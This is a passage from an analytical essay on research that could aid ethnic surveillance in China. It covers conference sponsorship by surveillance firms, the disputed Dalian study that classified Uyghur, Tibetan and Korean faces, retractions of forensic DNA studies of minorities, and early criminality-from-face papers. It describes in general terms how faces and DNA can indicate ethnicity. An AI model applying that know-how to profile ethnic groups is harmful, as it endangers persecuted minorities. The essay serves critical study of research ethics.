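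Forty-four percent of the sponsors had known military or surveillance ties, with 136 counted as military and 70 as surveillance. A sponsor with both counts as military, so the number involved in surveillance is probably higher than 70. About 30 percent of the sponsors with ties did not disclose them, meaning that outside sources documented the work but the company did not advertise it. American sponsors were more likely than Chinese ones to have ties of some kind (51 percent against 41 percent), but 31 percent of the Chinese sponsors had surveillance ties, compared with 13 percent of the American ones. Surveillance companies hardly appeared among the sponsors before about 2014, when face recognition was becoming much more accurate.

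Sponsorship is weaker evidence than a patent citation, because it doesn't connect a company to any particular paper. A company may sponsor a conference mainly to recruit graduates, and a conglomerate's defence contract may have nothing to do with cameras. Garcia and Katirai acknowledge that they can show correlation but not causation, and that they relied heavily on sources in English. One of them did most of the labelling, although the other reviewed every surveillance label. They also describe NATO-funded research that uses drones and trained honeybees to find landmines, which mainly helps civilians.

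Their case study of AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company, is more relevant to ethnic targeting than any of the percentages. In 2020 a workshop at ECCV held a contest to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour, which attracted 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions. AnyVision paid for the €2,000 in prizes and helped label the images. Its main clients include Israeli authorities, who use its systems in the occupied Palestinian territories. Face recognition tends to be less accurate for people who aren't white, so a company whose systems monitor Palestinians has a commercial interest in correcting this bias.

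Garcia and Katirai say the case confirms that even fairness research can be weaponised. It shows that AnyVision had a motive and access to the results, but not that any winning method ended up in its products. Still, the case illustrates how hard it would be to write a rule, because the contest did not single out any ethnic group for surveillance and an ethics reviewer would probably have praised its aims.

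### General methods or scarce data

*Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) found that only 5.5 percent of about 260,000 English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 addressed any of six surveillance tasks, including face recognition, person re-identification and crowd counting. This seems to contradict Kalluri's figure. The share in China was 6 percent, which is not unusually high. Roughly half of the papers from 2019 dealt with general-purpose tasks such as object detection.

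Acharya and colleagues sorted papers by the problem they tried to solve, while Kalluri and colleagues sorted them by the patents that later cited them. Even allowing for the loose keyword test, the difference in their results suggests that much of the research behind surveillance patents was not about surveillance. In person re-identification, for example, the most cited paper of 2019 suggested that general techniques for training neural networks had driven progress more than methods designed for the task, according to Acharya and colleagues.

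Ethnicity classification can build on general research in the same way. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) tested 41 publicly available models, most of which other researchers had built for general work with images. OpenAI trained one of them, CLIP, on 400 million captioned pictures. With a simple classifier added, the best of these models could sort faces into four ethnic groups with about 96 percent accuracy.

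This weakens the case for a narrow publication rule. If a conference rejected every paper that classifies a named ethnic group, a company building a Uyghur alarm would still have the face detectors, pretrained models and training techniques, and would lose only some published advice on the last step. In the formula for harmful use, the share that relies on the blocked papers is small and the chance of a substitute is high. A rule broad enough to cover the general methods would also restrict research used in driverless cars and medical imaging, and few people propose one. Abeba Birhane, who co-wrote the Kalluri study, suggests through Trinity College Dublin that researchers conscientiously object, cancel surveillance projects and inform the public, none of which requires a committee to guess how others will use a particular paper.

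People who favour narrower controls can reply that methods are plentiful because everyone publishes them, so companies are held back by a lack of data. The classifier that Sony and colleagues added still had to learn from faces with ethnic labels, and general models do much worse without them. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) reports that CLIP, with no extra training, correctly sorted 70.7 percent of faces into six broad racial categories. Random guessing would get about 17 percent, so CLIP had learned a good deal from captions alone, but the gap between 70.7 and 96 percent suggests that labels are valuable. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different categories. Neither test involved distinguishing Uyghurs from their neighbours, which is presumably harder.

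The best evidence that data are scarce comes from economics. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied Chinese face recognition companies that won contracts from public security agencies. Some agencies were in areas with many high-resolution street cameras, which probably gave their contractors access to a lot of video of faces, while others were in areas with few cameras. Over the next three years, companies with contracts in the areas with many cameras released about two more commercial software products than the other companies, and they also produced more software for the government. The two groups had followed similar paths before the contracts, and Beraja and colleagues found no sign that capital, reputation or political connections explained the difference.

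All of these companies could read the same published papers, so the result is a serious objection to the idea that only general methods matter. But Beraja and colleagues counted software products without measuring their accuracy, and didn't look at ethnicity classification. More importantly, the scarce data came from police cameras, so a Chinese company with a police contract can already get it. A published set of labelled faces would most help those without such access, such as a start-up hoping to win its first police contract or a foreign police force without ethnic records of its own.

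## The study that classified Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students by face

In August 2018 five researchers published *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, a study of which parts of a face best reveal whether someone is Uyghur, Tibetan or Korean. It appeared in *WIREs Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, a journal of the American publisher Wiley. Critics asked Wiley to retract the paper, partly because the Chinese police could use such research against the people it classified. Wiley rejected that argument, and its later notices about the paper concern ethics approval, the age of the photographs and a reused figure.

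### How the study worked

The researchers photographed 300 students, 100 from each group, at Dalian Minzu University, a technical university for ethnic minorities in north-eastern China. The students were 18 to 22 years old and faced the camera in good light, according to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*. The Koreans were probably members of China's Korean minority. Coda Story reported in 2019 that the researchers took more than 7,000 photographs, about 23 of each student. Chinese government foundations paid for the work. Four of the researchers were in China, and the fifth, Wanquan Liu, taught at Curtin University in Perth, Australia.

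The researchers compared several T-shaped regions of the face to find which one let a program identify a student's ethnic group most accurately. The best region, which they called T3, covered the eyes, nose and mouth and gave 78 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among three equal groups. They also found that the T-shaped regions were "not suitable for general face recognition", which means telling one person from another.

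The method would probably do worse on a street, where people don't pose and the light changes. Three hundred students at one university are also a small sample, however many pictures the researchers took of each. If they used pictures of the same student for both training and testing, the program could have scored higher by recognizing individuals. Its score of 78 percent is above the 70 percent that China's police ministry asked for in its unpublished 2017 draft standard, but the two figures measure different tasks. In most of China, a police camera has to pick out a few Uyghurs from a mostly Han crowd, and the study included no Han students.

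### What 78 percent would mean on a street

Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera, and 100 of them belong to the group the police are looking for. The software flags 78 percent of that group and wrongly flags 22 percent of everyone else. That makes 78 members of the group and 2,178 other people, so only about 3.5 percent of the 2,256 flags are correct.

Both error rates are assumptions. The study reported how often a program chose the right label out of three, which doesn't determine how often a camera would mistake a Han passer-by for a Uyghur. If the program's mistakes split evenly between the two wrong labels, it would call only 11 percent of the Tibetans and Koreans Uyghur. But a program with just these three labels has to give one of them to every Han face too, and if it spread them evenly, it would call a third of Han people Uyghur. The result depends heavily on this one number:

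| Share of other people wrongly flagged | Wrong flags | Right flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33 percent | 3,300 | 78 | 2.3 percent |
| 22 percent | 2,178 | 78 | 3.5 percent |
| 11 percent | 1,089 | 78 | 6.7 percent |
| 0.8 percent | 79 | 78 | 50 percent |

The result depends just as much on the share of Uyghurs in the crowd. Uyghurs make up less than 1 percent of China's population, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns*, so the example, if anything, overstates their share in a typical Chinese city. If half of the crowd were Uyghurs, 78 percent of the flags would be right at the original error rates. The share in Xinjiang is close to that, but police there have the least use for such software.

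Police could try to make fewer mistakes by waiting until several cameras have flagged the same person. If the errors were independent, a second flag would raise the chance that the person is a Uyghur from 3.5 to 11 percent, and a third to 31 percent. But the pattern in *One Label, One Billion Faces* suggests that the errors aren't independent, so if the software mistakes a Han person for a Uyghur at one camera, it will probably do so again at the next.

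### How an inaccurate system can still do harm

An officer who gets an alarm can check the person's identity card, which records ethnicity. In the example, the software would reduce the number of people officers have to check for every Uyghur they find from 100 to 29. A Han person flagged by mistake would lose a few minutes, while a Uyghur might be questioned or added to a police file. The targeted group could therefore suffer most of the harm even though it receives only a small fraction of the flags.

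Officers may also believe a result that means little. RNZ's *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs* quotes a critic of a different technology, software said to detect emotions from faces. The critic says the people tested are understandably nervous, "and that's taken as an indication of guilt".

People can change their behaviour because of a system that has never flagged them. Someone who believes that a camera can recognise Uyghurs may stay away from a mosque, whether or not it can. Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at the University of Leuven in Belgium, has campaigned since 2019 for the retraction of the Dalian paper. He told the *Washington Post* that China's biometric monitoring of Uyghurs and Tibetans was "a very effective psychological pressure tool", according to Pesquisa FAPESP.

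The paper's modest accuracy is therefore a poor reason to consider it harmless. However, Coda Story found no evidence that Xinjiang's police or Chinese surveillance companies had applied its conclusions.

### From a tweet to an expression of concern

Hardly anyone noticed the paper for its first nine months. At the end of May 2019, Os Keyes, a doctoral student, posted its abstract on Twitter and remarked on how many recent papers were about building face recognition for Uyghurs. More than 500 people shared the post. The journal's editor-in-chief, Witold Pedrycz, responded that the paper had passed a "stringent editorial process". He acknowledged that others might use face recognition for "possible unexpected malicious purposes", which he said the editors and Wiley did not support. But the *New York Times* had described the police's use of software to look for Uyghurs in April, so this kind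 of use could already be expected.

The Australian television programme *Four Corners* then covered Liu's part in the study. Curtin University's statement, *Four Corners report*, describes the allegation that Chinese authorities may have used the work to help recognise Uyghurs. Curtin also condemned the use of AI for ethnic profiling that harms or persecutes anyone.

In September 2019 four researchers asked Wiley to retract the paper, according to the Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science*. Moreau was one of them. They cited the potential for abuse and doubts about whether the students had consented, according to The Bookseller. The paper did not mention consent.

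Wiley declined in a reply that IPVM dates to November 2019. The publisher said it was aware of the persecution of the Uyghurs, but that the article was "about a specific technology, not any application of that technology". It added that most face recognition had been designed using white people, and that the research "is enriched by expanding beyond white, Caucasian subjects". In December, after Moreau criticised biometric research in *Nature* and the *New York Times* reported on the subject, Wiley said it would reconsider.

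The journal published a notice titled *Expression of Concern* (2020) in September 2020, a year after the request. The authors had told the journal that they collected the data in 2014, but images from the same dataset seemed to appear in a paper from 2010 and in another from 2018 that dated the collection to 2012. The study's first figure also appeared to be the same as one in the 2018 paper, without citation or permission. The authors could not resolve the conflicting dates. The notice does not discuss consent or how the method might be used.

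### What Curtin found and what Wiley accepted

Curtin's investigation took about two years. In August 2021 the university wrote to Moreau that Liu had breached the Australian research code by not obtaining ethics approval or the students' informed consent. Liu had also wrongly claimed co-authorship after being only "technically" involved, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese facial recognition scholar ‘ignored questions, went home’* (2021). A university executive told Moreau that Liu had fallen ill during the investigation, refused to respond to some of the allegations and resigned. Liu had joined Sun Yat-sen University in southern China that May.

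Curtin also had to explain how it had missed the study. Needham (2021), in *Aussie uni says Chinese Uyghur study breached ethics code*, quotes its answer that Liu did the research informally, without a contract, although the paper named Curtin as Liu's employer. Belot (2021), in *Curtin University lobbies for retraction of unethical AI study*, reports that Curtin has since introduced a framework for informal research and told academics to keep a current register of their interests. These measures still depend on academics disclosing what they do, since a board can only review the studies that researchers submit.

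Curtin repeatedly asked Wiley to retract the paper and to remove the university's name from it. Wiley said it was reviewing the paper again, and in January 2022 it published a note under the paper's title, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022). According to the note, Curtin had neither known about nor approved the research, but the authors "did receive ethics and consent approval from Dalian Minzu University". Wiley left the paper in place and removed only Liu's affiliation with Curtin, which protected the university's reputation but did nothing for the students.

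The university's approval looks weak. IPVM obtained the approval letter and consent form that the researchers had sent to Wiley. The letter, from Dalian Minzu University, is dated two months after they submitted the paper, although an ethics committee should approve a study before it starts. The consent form is undated and unsigned. It describes the research as non-commercial but does not mention that the researchers would use students' faces to identify particular ethnicities. A university can approve a study that its participants did not understand, and Wiley's note does not address that possibility.

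In March 2024 the journal corrected its expression of concern after a third party sent it new information. *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024) adds a 2012 master's thesis that contains at least one similar face image and whose author thanked the study's corresponding author for guidance. This makes the 2014 date still harder to believe. The correction, which appears to be the most recent notice about the paper, kept the expression of concern in place but did not retract the paper.

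The dispute over dates matters because it bears on consent. If the researchers took the photographs in 2010, or even in 2014, they did so years before China began detaining Uyghurs on a large scale in 2017, so no consent form could have warned the students about the detentions. The risk to Uyghurs was much greater by the time the paper came out, and nobody seems to have asked the students for consent again.

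### The related paper that the IEEE retracted

The IEEE, an American engineers' association and large journal publisher, retracted a paper based on the Dalian faces. IPVM reports that it did so because the face database had been deleted and the authors did not respond when asked whether they had obtained consent. Times Higher Education names the journal as *IEEE Access*, while Belot names the *IEEE Open Journal of the Computer Society* and refers to "studies", so the IEEE may have retracted more than one.

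Wiley and the IEEE therefore reached opposite decisions on papers that used the same collection of faces. The IEEE retracted its paper because the authors did not answer questions about consent. Wiley had at least received an approval letter and a form, and it warned readers because its authors had not answered questions about dates. That difference in paperwork may explain the different outcomes, but it is weak evidence of which paper was more dangerous.

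Deleting the database probably protected the students from misuse of their images, but it also meant that nobody could check the paper. If publishers regularly retract papers because the data can't be checked, researchers who have collected images of faces improperly will have a motive to keep them.

### Technology and application

The study's own results refute Wiley's point about diversity. Training face recognition on more Asian faces could make it fairer, but IPVM objects that the paper is about ethnicity recognition. The study also reported that its T-shaped regions were unsuitable for recognising individuals, so the finding would not help a Uyghur whose phone fails to recognise their face.

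The distinction between a technology and its application is harder to dismiss. Editors can't choose who reads a paper or know what those readers will build. Elsevier, another large publisher, made the same point about genetic data when it told The Bookseller that it was "unable to control the potential misuse" of articles after publication. If possible police use were enough for retraction, journals would have to retract much of the computer vision literature, judging by the patents that Kalluri and colleagues collected.

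However, a program that can only answer "Uyghur", "Tibetan" or "Korean" has very few uses, unlike a method for finding objects in pictures. The authors suggested that their results might help anthropologists study how facial features evolved. They also wrote that face recognition had "great application potential" in border control, customs checks and public security. Such remarks are routine in the introductions to technical papers and are weak evidence of the authors' intentions, but they make it difficult for the publisher to treat the applications as separate from the paper.

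The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, argues that Wiley's position is inconsistent. Wiley accepts that the students had to give informed consent, but they could only do so if they knew what the research was for, so its use matters. This is a good objection to the idea that a study can be judged without regard to its purpose. It doesn't justify retracting a study for likely misuse, because a journal can require researchers to disclose a purpose without judging whether that purpose is acceptable.

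Consent is also a separate issue from how the research might be used. If all 300 students had read a full account of the project and signed consent forms, the objection about consent would disappear, but the danger to millions of other Uyghurs, who were never asked, would be the same. If a researcher secretly photographed students to improve the fit of glasses, the study would breach the rules on consent, but hardly anyone would fear what the police might do with it. A rule about consent protects the people in the photographs, but it blocks research on ethnic targeting only when that research happens to be badly documented.

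Publishers have understandable reasons to prefer such a rule. An editor can check whether researchers have a consent form, but cannot see how police in Hangzhou use their cameras. A retraction for a missing form is also easier to defend against authors who object. Wiley's 2022 note shows the rule's weakness, because it relied on approval from Dalian Minzu University, in China, for research on minorities whom the Chinese state represses. The university may have acted in good faith, but it was badly placed to tell the government that such research was too dangerous to do.

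Moreau wants publishers to judge the research itself. "Do we really need to have models that [track] groups like Tibetans and Uyghurs", Moreau asked IPVM, and compared the field's behaviour to "playing with fire in an arsenal". Moreau considers researchers morally disengaged when they call technology neutral and blame only its users, and also told IPVM that "we should block certain types of research from China". James Leibold, a scholar at La Trobe University in Australia who studies ethnicity in China, told Coda Story there was a "significant possibility" that the study would harm minorities, because Chinese police already practise racial profiling.

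Publishers have resisted the country-based part of this proposal. Ed Gerstner, the director of journal policy at Springer Nature, told the South China Morning Post that it was not appropriate to boycott whole countries and that each paper should be assessed on its own merits. Journals could instead adopt a narrower rule and refuse papers whose main result is a way to identify members of a group that a government is persecuting. Editors would have to decide which groups are persecuted, and they would sometimes be wrong or face political pressure, although the decision would not have been difficult for Uyghurs in 2018.

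### What the dispute stopped

The paper stayed online throughout, and Coda Story noted in 2019 that anyone could read it for free. Even a prompt retraction would have left similar research available. In 2016 China's main biometrics conference published a paper on using deep neural networks to tell Uyghur faces from Han faces, a task closer to police surveillance than telling three minorities apart. In 2017 the IEEE published a study from Xinjiang University describing a database of face photos of at least 800 Uyghur and Kazakh volunteers, in different poses and lighting. Curtin also had no control over any work Liu did after moving to Sun Yat-sen University.

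Public attention had some effect outside the journal. Imperial College London was hosting a face recognition contest whose sponsors included DeepGlint, a Chinese company that advertised Uyghur recognition to police. The organisers removed DeepGlint after Coda Story asked about it, which reduced the company's publicity but presumably didn't affect its technology.

The publishers' own rules changed more. During the wider controversy, which also led to retractions of genetic studies, Springer Nature told authors and editors that the need for consent applied to biometric data as well as clinical data. Elsevier said it was developing guidelines for face recognition research, according to Times Higher Education's *Publishers urged to take stronger stance on Uighur persecution* (2020). In the same article, Joanne Smith Finley, a specialist in Chinese studies at Newcastle University, said that merely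 asking authors whether they had sought consent was "far from adequate or ethical". She said people in Xinjiang would agree to anything to keep themselves and their families out of the camps. The students in Dalian were in a different position, because they were more than a thousand miles from Xinjiang and the photographs may predate the camps. But a similar study today could satisfy a consent rule with signatures from students who were afraid to refuse.

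## Retractions of DNA studies of Uyghurs and Tibetans

Journals have retracted far more genetic studies of Chinese minorities than studies of their faces. By early 2024, complaints from Yves Moreau, who also campaigned against the Dalian face study, had led journals to retract 30 papers that used genetic or other biometric data, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Signs of forced consent*. Genetics therefore offers more evidence than face research about what happens after a retraction.

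### What police can learn from DNA

People's DNA is mostly identical, and these studies look at the places where it differs. Some variants are more common in one population than in another. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 60 percent in one group and 20 percent in another. Finding it in a sample triples the odds that the sample came from the first group, and not finding it halves them. One such marker is weak evidence, but if a sample has the variant at six of ten independent markers and lacks it at four, the odds shift by 3⁶ × 0.5⁴, or a factor of about 46. One of the retracted studies tested a set of 28 ancestry markers. Another used a variant linked to life at high altitude to estimate whether a person's ancestors came from the Tibetan Plateau.

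Models of height add up many small effects:

**Predicted height = average height + sum over all variants of (copies the person carries × effect of each copy)**

Researchers estimate the effects of genetic variants on height from people whose DNA and height they already know. Faces are harder because no single number describes them. Researchers mark points on three-dimensional photographs and check which variants are associated with which shapes and distances between points. A 2018 study of 715 Uyghurs, by several of the researchers whose work journals later retracted, compared one well-known variant with 136 facial measurements and found a link to eight, which is far from enough to produce a recognisable portrait.

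Police are interested because DNA from a crime scene often matches nobody on file, and a prediction of ancestry or appearance could then shorten the list of suspects. Erasmus Magazine's *Controversial studies by EMC researcher using Uighur DNA retracted* gives the example of reconstructing a face. Police also need to know how common a DNA profile is in each population, since a match is weaker evidence if many people share the profile. Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons almost unchanged, so Chinese police can sample some men and build family trees that cover many more, as The Intercept's *Journal Retracts Paper Based on DNA of Vulnerable Chinese Minorities* explains.

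Forensic scientists in many countries do similar work. But the authorities in Xinjiang and Tibet have collected DNA from nearly all residents, so published prediction methods probably add little to ethnic targeting there. The methods could be more useful for tracing people who aren't in a police database.

### The main retractions

In 2021 two journals owned by the publisher Springer Nature retracted studies on predicting Uyghurs' appearance from DNA. *Human Genetics* withdrew one on the facial shape of 612 people on August 30, and the *International Journal of Legal Medicine* withdrew one on the height of 689 men on September 7. The authors included Li Caixia, chief forensic scientist at China's Ministry of Public Security, according to a *New York Times* report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. *Chinese genetics of Uyghur face prediction*, a post on the blog For Better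 Science, reproduces the notice on facial shape, in which the editors say the ethics documents contained "insufficient information related to the scope of the study". The notice on height was very similar. The authors objected to both retractions. An ethics committee at the ministry's own forensic institute had approved the height study. The legal medicine journal also retracted two papers on ancestry by Li's team.

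In December 2021 *Human Genetics* retracted a much larger study of DNA from nearly 38,000 men across China because of doubts about how the researchers had obtained consent. At least nine of its 30 authors worked for police departments or police academies. Three authors, including the two lead authors, agreed to the retraction, which is unusual in these cases.

The next major case involved three forensic geneticists at the University of Copenhagen. In 2023 Elsevier's *Forensic Science International: Genetics* retracted their 2019 study, which had used blood and saliva from Uyghurs and Kazakhs in Xinjiang. According to Radio Free Asia's *Retracted study was based on unethically collected Uyghur DNA samples, experts contend*, one of the three is also listed as affiliated with Xinjiang Police College. The same three had published another study of Uyghur DNA in *Forensic Sciences Research*, stating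 that Danish law did not require ethics approval. The publisher consulted the university and the local ethics committee but could not establish whether this was true. It retracted the paper in November 2025, over the authors' objections, in *Retraction of: Sequencing of Human Identification Markers in an Uyghur Population* (2025).

The largest batch of retractions came in February 2024, when Wiley's *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 papers from China. Hawkins (2024), in *Genetics journal retracts 18 papers from China due to human rights concerns*, describes one that used blood from 120 Tibetans in Lhasa and another that used blood from 340 Uyghurs in Kashgar. Wiley's review found "inconsistencies between the consent documentation and the research reported". Wiley also withdrew the data, because the participants had not agreed to public sharing and someone might have used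 the data to identify them. The notice *Retraction: Forensic features and genetic background exploration* (2024) gives the same reasons for retracting a paper on five Han populations in northern China, which suggests that Wiley was judging paperwork rather than the danger to a particular group.

There seems to be no published total for 2025 or 2026, but at least three retractions have followed the count of 30, which brings the total to 33 or more. The three are one in *Scientific Reports* in June 2024, the Copenhagen paper of November 2025, and a study of the Qiang people of south-western China, for which the Frontiers Editorial Office's *Retraction* (2025) cites a lack of appropriate consent. Moreau believes that about 1,000 papers need ethical reassessment, according to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research.

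### From complaint to retraction

Most of these cases began with a complaint from outside the journal. Moreau found the 18 Wiley papers through an automated search he periodically runs for papers on ethically charged topics, according to The Intercept (2021). After a complaint, the publisher asks the authors for consent forms and proof of ethics approval, and retracts the paper if these are missing or don't fit the research. Sometimes the publisher also contacts the ethics committee. When Frontiers did this for a study of Xinjiang's population, the committee could not confirm that it had reviewed the work, according to the notice *Retraction: The heart of silk road "Xinjiang"* (2024). Journalists can also prompt an investigation. Elsevier told the South China Morning Post that it was investigating several papers the newspaper had identified.

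Journals' own checks have a poor record. Veltman (2025), who was on the editorial board of *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, reports in *Ethics in editorship* that no board member had noticed the papers. Moreau wrote to the editor-in-chief on March 14, 2021, got no clear response despite several reminders, and took the matter to the whole board and to Wiley on June 14. Eight of the 25 board members later resigned in protest. Veltman stayed to keep up the pressure, waited almost three years for the retractions, and then resigned too.

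| Journal and subject | Result | Time from complaint to result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *PLOS ONE*, Tibetans | Retraction | 3 months |
| *Forensic Sciences Research*, Xibe people | Retraction | 4 months |
| *Forensic Sciences Research*, five ethnic groups | Correction; paper kept | 11 months |
| *Human Genetics*, nearly 38,000 men | Retraction | 18 months |
| *Forensic Sciences Research*, Uyghurs | Retraction | About 2 years |
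| *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, 18 papers | Retraction | 35 months |

Wiley attributed its delay to the number of papers and institutions involved and to the need for translation. Those reasons explain part of the delay, but not the three months without a clear reply from the editor. Delays also occur at other publishers and with studies that don't involve DNA. According to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal*, Springer Nature's *BMC Public Health* took four months to retract a study linked to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation. But many investigations take far longer. Moreau's group had reported more than 100 papers by early 2024, and at least 70 of them had been under investigation for over two years.

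Some of the questioned papers were not retracted. The publisher MDPI found no ethical fault in seven articles that Moreau had questioned, though it introduced extra scrutiny of studies of vulnerable groups in mid-2021. The study of five ethnic groups in the table remained published because its authors produced the missing documents. According to *Correction to: Genetic Polymorphisms of 21 STR Loci* (2025), their approval came from the Academy of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Justice. The academy also funds the journal.

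In 2022, *Scientific Reports* removed the genetic data from a paper on 1,842 people from four ethnic groups in Xinjiang because the participants had not consented to its publication (Zhan, Adnan and colleagues, 2022, *Author Correction*). Two years later, the editors retracted the whole paper because a police officer may have been part of the team that collected the blood, which could have compromised the participants' freedom to refuse (Zhan, Adnan and colleagues, 2024, *Retraction Note*). Two of the six authors disagreed, including Dennis McNevin, an Australian forensic scientist, who told *Nature* that it was "not unusual for police to help facilitate" such research.

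### Consent under mass detention

Moreau told Hawkins that the presence of authors from the public security authorities "voids any notion of free informed consent". The evidence of coercion in state DNA collection is strong. For Better Science quotes a Human Rights Watch report on a free medical check-up programme in Xinjiang that officials used to collect blood for the police. A Uyghur from Kashgar told Human Rights Watch that refusing would have been seen as disloyal. Qelbinur Sidiq, a witness at the Uyghur Tribunal, described being made to give blood, fingerprints and a retina scan in 2016.

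Direct evidence about the research samples is scarcer. The researchers who studied facial shape said that all 612 participants were volunteers who had signed consent forms in their own language. When *New York Times* reporters went to the participants' town, the police stopped them from interviewing residents. So the critics' case rests mainly on the fear of the camps that Joanne Smith Finley described, and it doesn't need proof that any particular person was forced. That reasoning seems right for research in which the police take part. But it also means that asking for better consent forms is pointless, and that journals should have refused the work however complete its records were.

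It is harder to say how far this reasoning extends. Applied to all research, it would exclude Uyghurs and Tibetans from medical studies that might help them. Doctors often judge whether a rare genetic variant caused a child's illness by checking how common it is among healthy people from the same population. Without data on Uyghurs, they could mistake a harmless variant for the cause of a Uyghur child's illness. Pesquisa FAPESP notes that removing samples from genetic databases also makes minorities less represented in them.

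This objection is weak against a rule limited to forensic research, because forensic researchers have not neglected minorities. Moreau calculated that, relative to population, forensic geneticists in China had studied Tibetans 40 times and Uyghurs 30 times as intensively as Han people. About half of the forensic population studies had an author from the police, the judiciary or a related institution. Police laboratories choose markers that tell people apart, and these usually provide little information about disease. *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* adopted such a rule in 2023, when it stopped considering studies that involve forensic genetic analysis. It can still publish research on inherited deafness in any population.

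A reader commenting at Retraction Watch proposed another safeguard, modelled on the special rules for research on prisoners, that would also require consent from internationally recognised representatives of the minority. Chinese officials seem very unlikely to let exiled Uyghurs veto a study in Xinjiang, so this would probably be a ban in practice.

David Curtis, then editor-in-chief of *Annals of Human Genetics*, Moreau and two others wanted to go much further, and wrote a letter calling for a boycott of Chinese medical and scientific publications. *Science journal editor says he quit over China boycott article* (Weaver, 2021) reports that Wiley, the journal's publisher, blocked the letter and Curtis resigned. The *Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *JAMA* also declined it and argued that a boycott would be unfair and counterproductive, according to McConnell's *Is a Publication Boycott of Chinese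 Science a Justifiable Response*. Curtis had also rejected several manuscripts without peer review in December 2020. His successors, Thomas and Ekong, called those rejections wrong and promised to reconsider the papers.

A boycott would be unfair because it would punish a cancer researcher in Shanghai for what the police do in Kashgar. It would also miss abuses elsewhere. Veronika Lipphardt, a historian of science at the University of Freiburg, told The Intercept that police forces around the world, including in democracies, had collected data from marginalised people in similar ways. A rule about police involvement in sampling would cover those cases regardless of an author's nationality.

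### What the retractions changed

By the time *Human Genetics* retracted its study of nearly 38,000 men, more than two dozen other papers had used the findings. The men's profiles, without names, were still in a database at the Charité hospital in Berlin, run by one of the study's lead authors. Anyone could search the database online, and police around the world use it to estimate where a suspect's family comes from. Repositories are supposed to remove records from retracted papers, and in 2023 an advisory board of the International Society of Forensic Genetics suggested that curators also discard data probably collected without consent. There is no public evidence of whether the Berlin database has removed these profiles, or whether the papers that used the findings have been corrected.

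Some papers appeared in other journals instead. Moreau thinks that closer scrutiny at specialist forensic journals pushed authors towards *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, which had rarely covered their subject. The timing fits, but nobody seems to have checked whether other journals had rejected the 18 papers first, and Veltman still doesn't know why they were submitted there. A clearer case of displacement is a study of gene activity in Uyghurs. One journal accepted it, then declined to publish it just before the planned date in January 2023, with only a vague reference to a task force on injustice in genetic research. *National Science Review* published it instead. In an accompanying editorial, *The genetics of race differentiation*, Wu (2023) complains that the first journal gave no clear explanation. The study had no obvious police use, so the refusal may have delayed its publication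 without protecting anyone.

Oxford University Press also stopped publishing an entire journal, *Forensic Sciences Research*, at the end of 2025 after years of criticism, according to The Independent's *Oxford University Press halts publication of China-sponsored journal after years of outrage* (2025). The journal moved to KeAi, Elsevier's publishing partner in China. Authors can still publish there, and KeAi is waiving the $1,000 author fee for papers submitted before December 31, 2026, according to its *Open Access* page.

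Researchers have also continued to collect DNA from Chinese minorities. *Maternal genomic legacy of Altaic-speaking populations reveals broad Eurasian maternal lineage diversity* used saliva from 5,373 Manchu, 3,408 Mongolian and 493 Kazakh people. A hospital ethics committee in Sichuan approved the study in 2024. It concerns population history, and nothing suggests that the police were involved. Work on predicting faces from DNA has continued as well, with larger samples. *De Novo Reconstruction of 3D Human Facial Images from DNA Sequence*, from 2025, used data from 10,970 people in three groups in China, one of which was explicitly Han. If the method works, police could try to adapt it to Uyghurs using samples they already hold.

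Retraction may discourage academics more than police. In early 2024 the Chinese government required universities to list every paper retracted in the previous three years, so a retraction could now hurt a career in China as well as abroad. This could affect the police too if they depend on university scientists. Tang Kun, a Shanghai geneticist listed as an author on the retracted study of facial shape, told the *New York Times* that he had stopped working with the police in 2017 because their samples and research were "subpar". "You overestimate how genius the Chinese police is", he said. But Tang stopped before any of the retractions, and no study has measured whether the retractions led other scientists to stop.

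There is also no evidence that a retraction has led the police to take fewer samples or give up a method. Officers helped write many of these papers, so they had the DNA and the results before any editor saw them.

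## Papers claiming to read criminality or sexual orientation from faces

Between 2016 and 2020, several teams of researchers claimed that software could tell from a photograph of someone's face whether they were a criminal, or whether they were gay. Critics disputed whether the research was true, sometimes before the paper was published. By contrast, editors retracted the genetic studies mainly over consent, often years after publication.

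These papers are precedents for research on ethnic targeting, although none of them set out to identify an ethnic group. Their authors, critics and publishers tried most of the responses available for such research. The papers on criminality are also directly linked to ethnicity. Police arrest some groups at higher rates than others, so a program that learns from photographs of arrested people can end up sorting faces by race.

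### Criminals from the police, everyone else from the web

For a preprint now titled *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) collected ID-style photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars. They labelled 730 of the men criminals. Police had published 330 of these men's pictures to find wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the other 400 under a confidentiality agreement. The pictures of the 1,126 non-criminals came from the web. The best of four programs classified 89.5 percent of the men correctly, whereas always answering "non-criminal" would have scored 61 percent.

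The photographs of criminals all came from a police source and the others came from the web, so the program may only have learned to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, point out that any difference between the sources matches the labels perfectly, so a neural network will use it.

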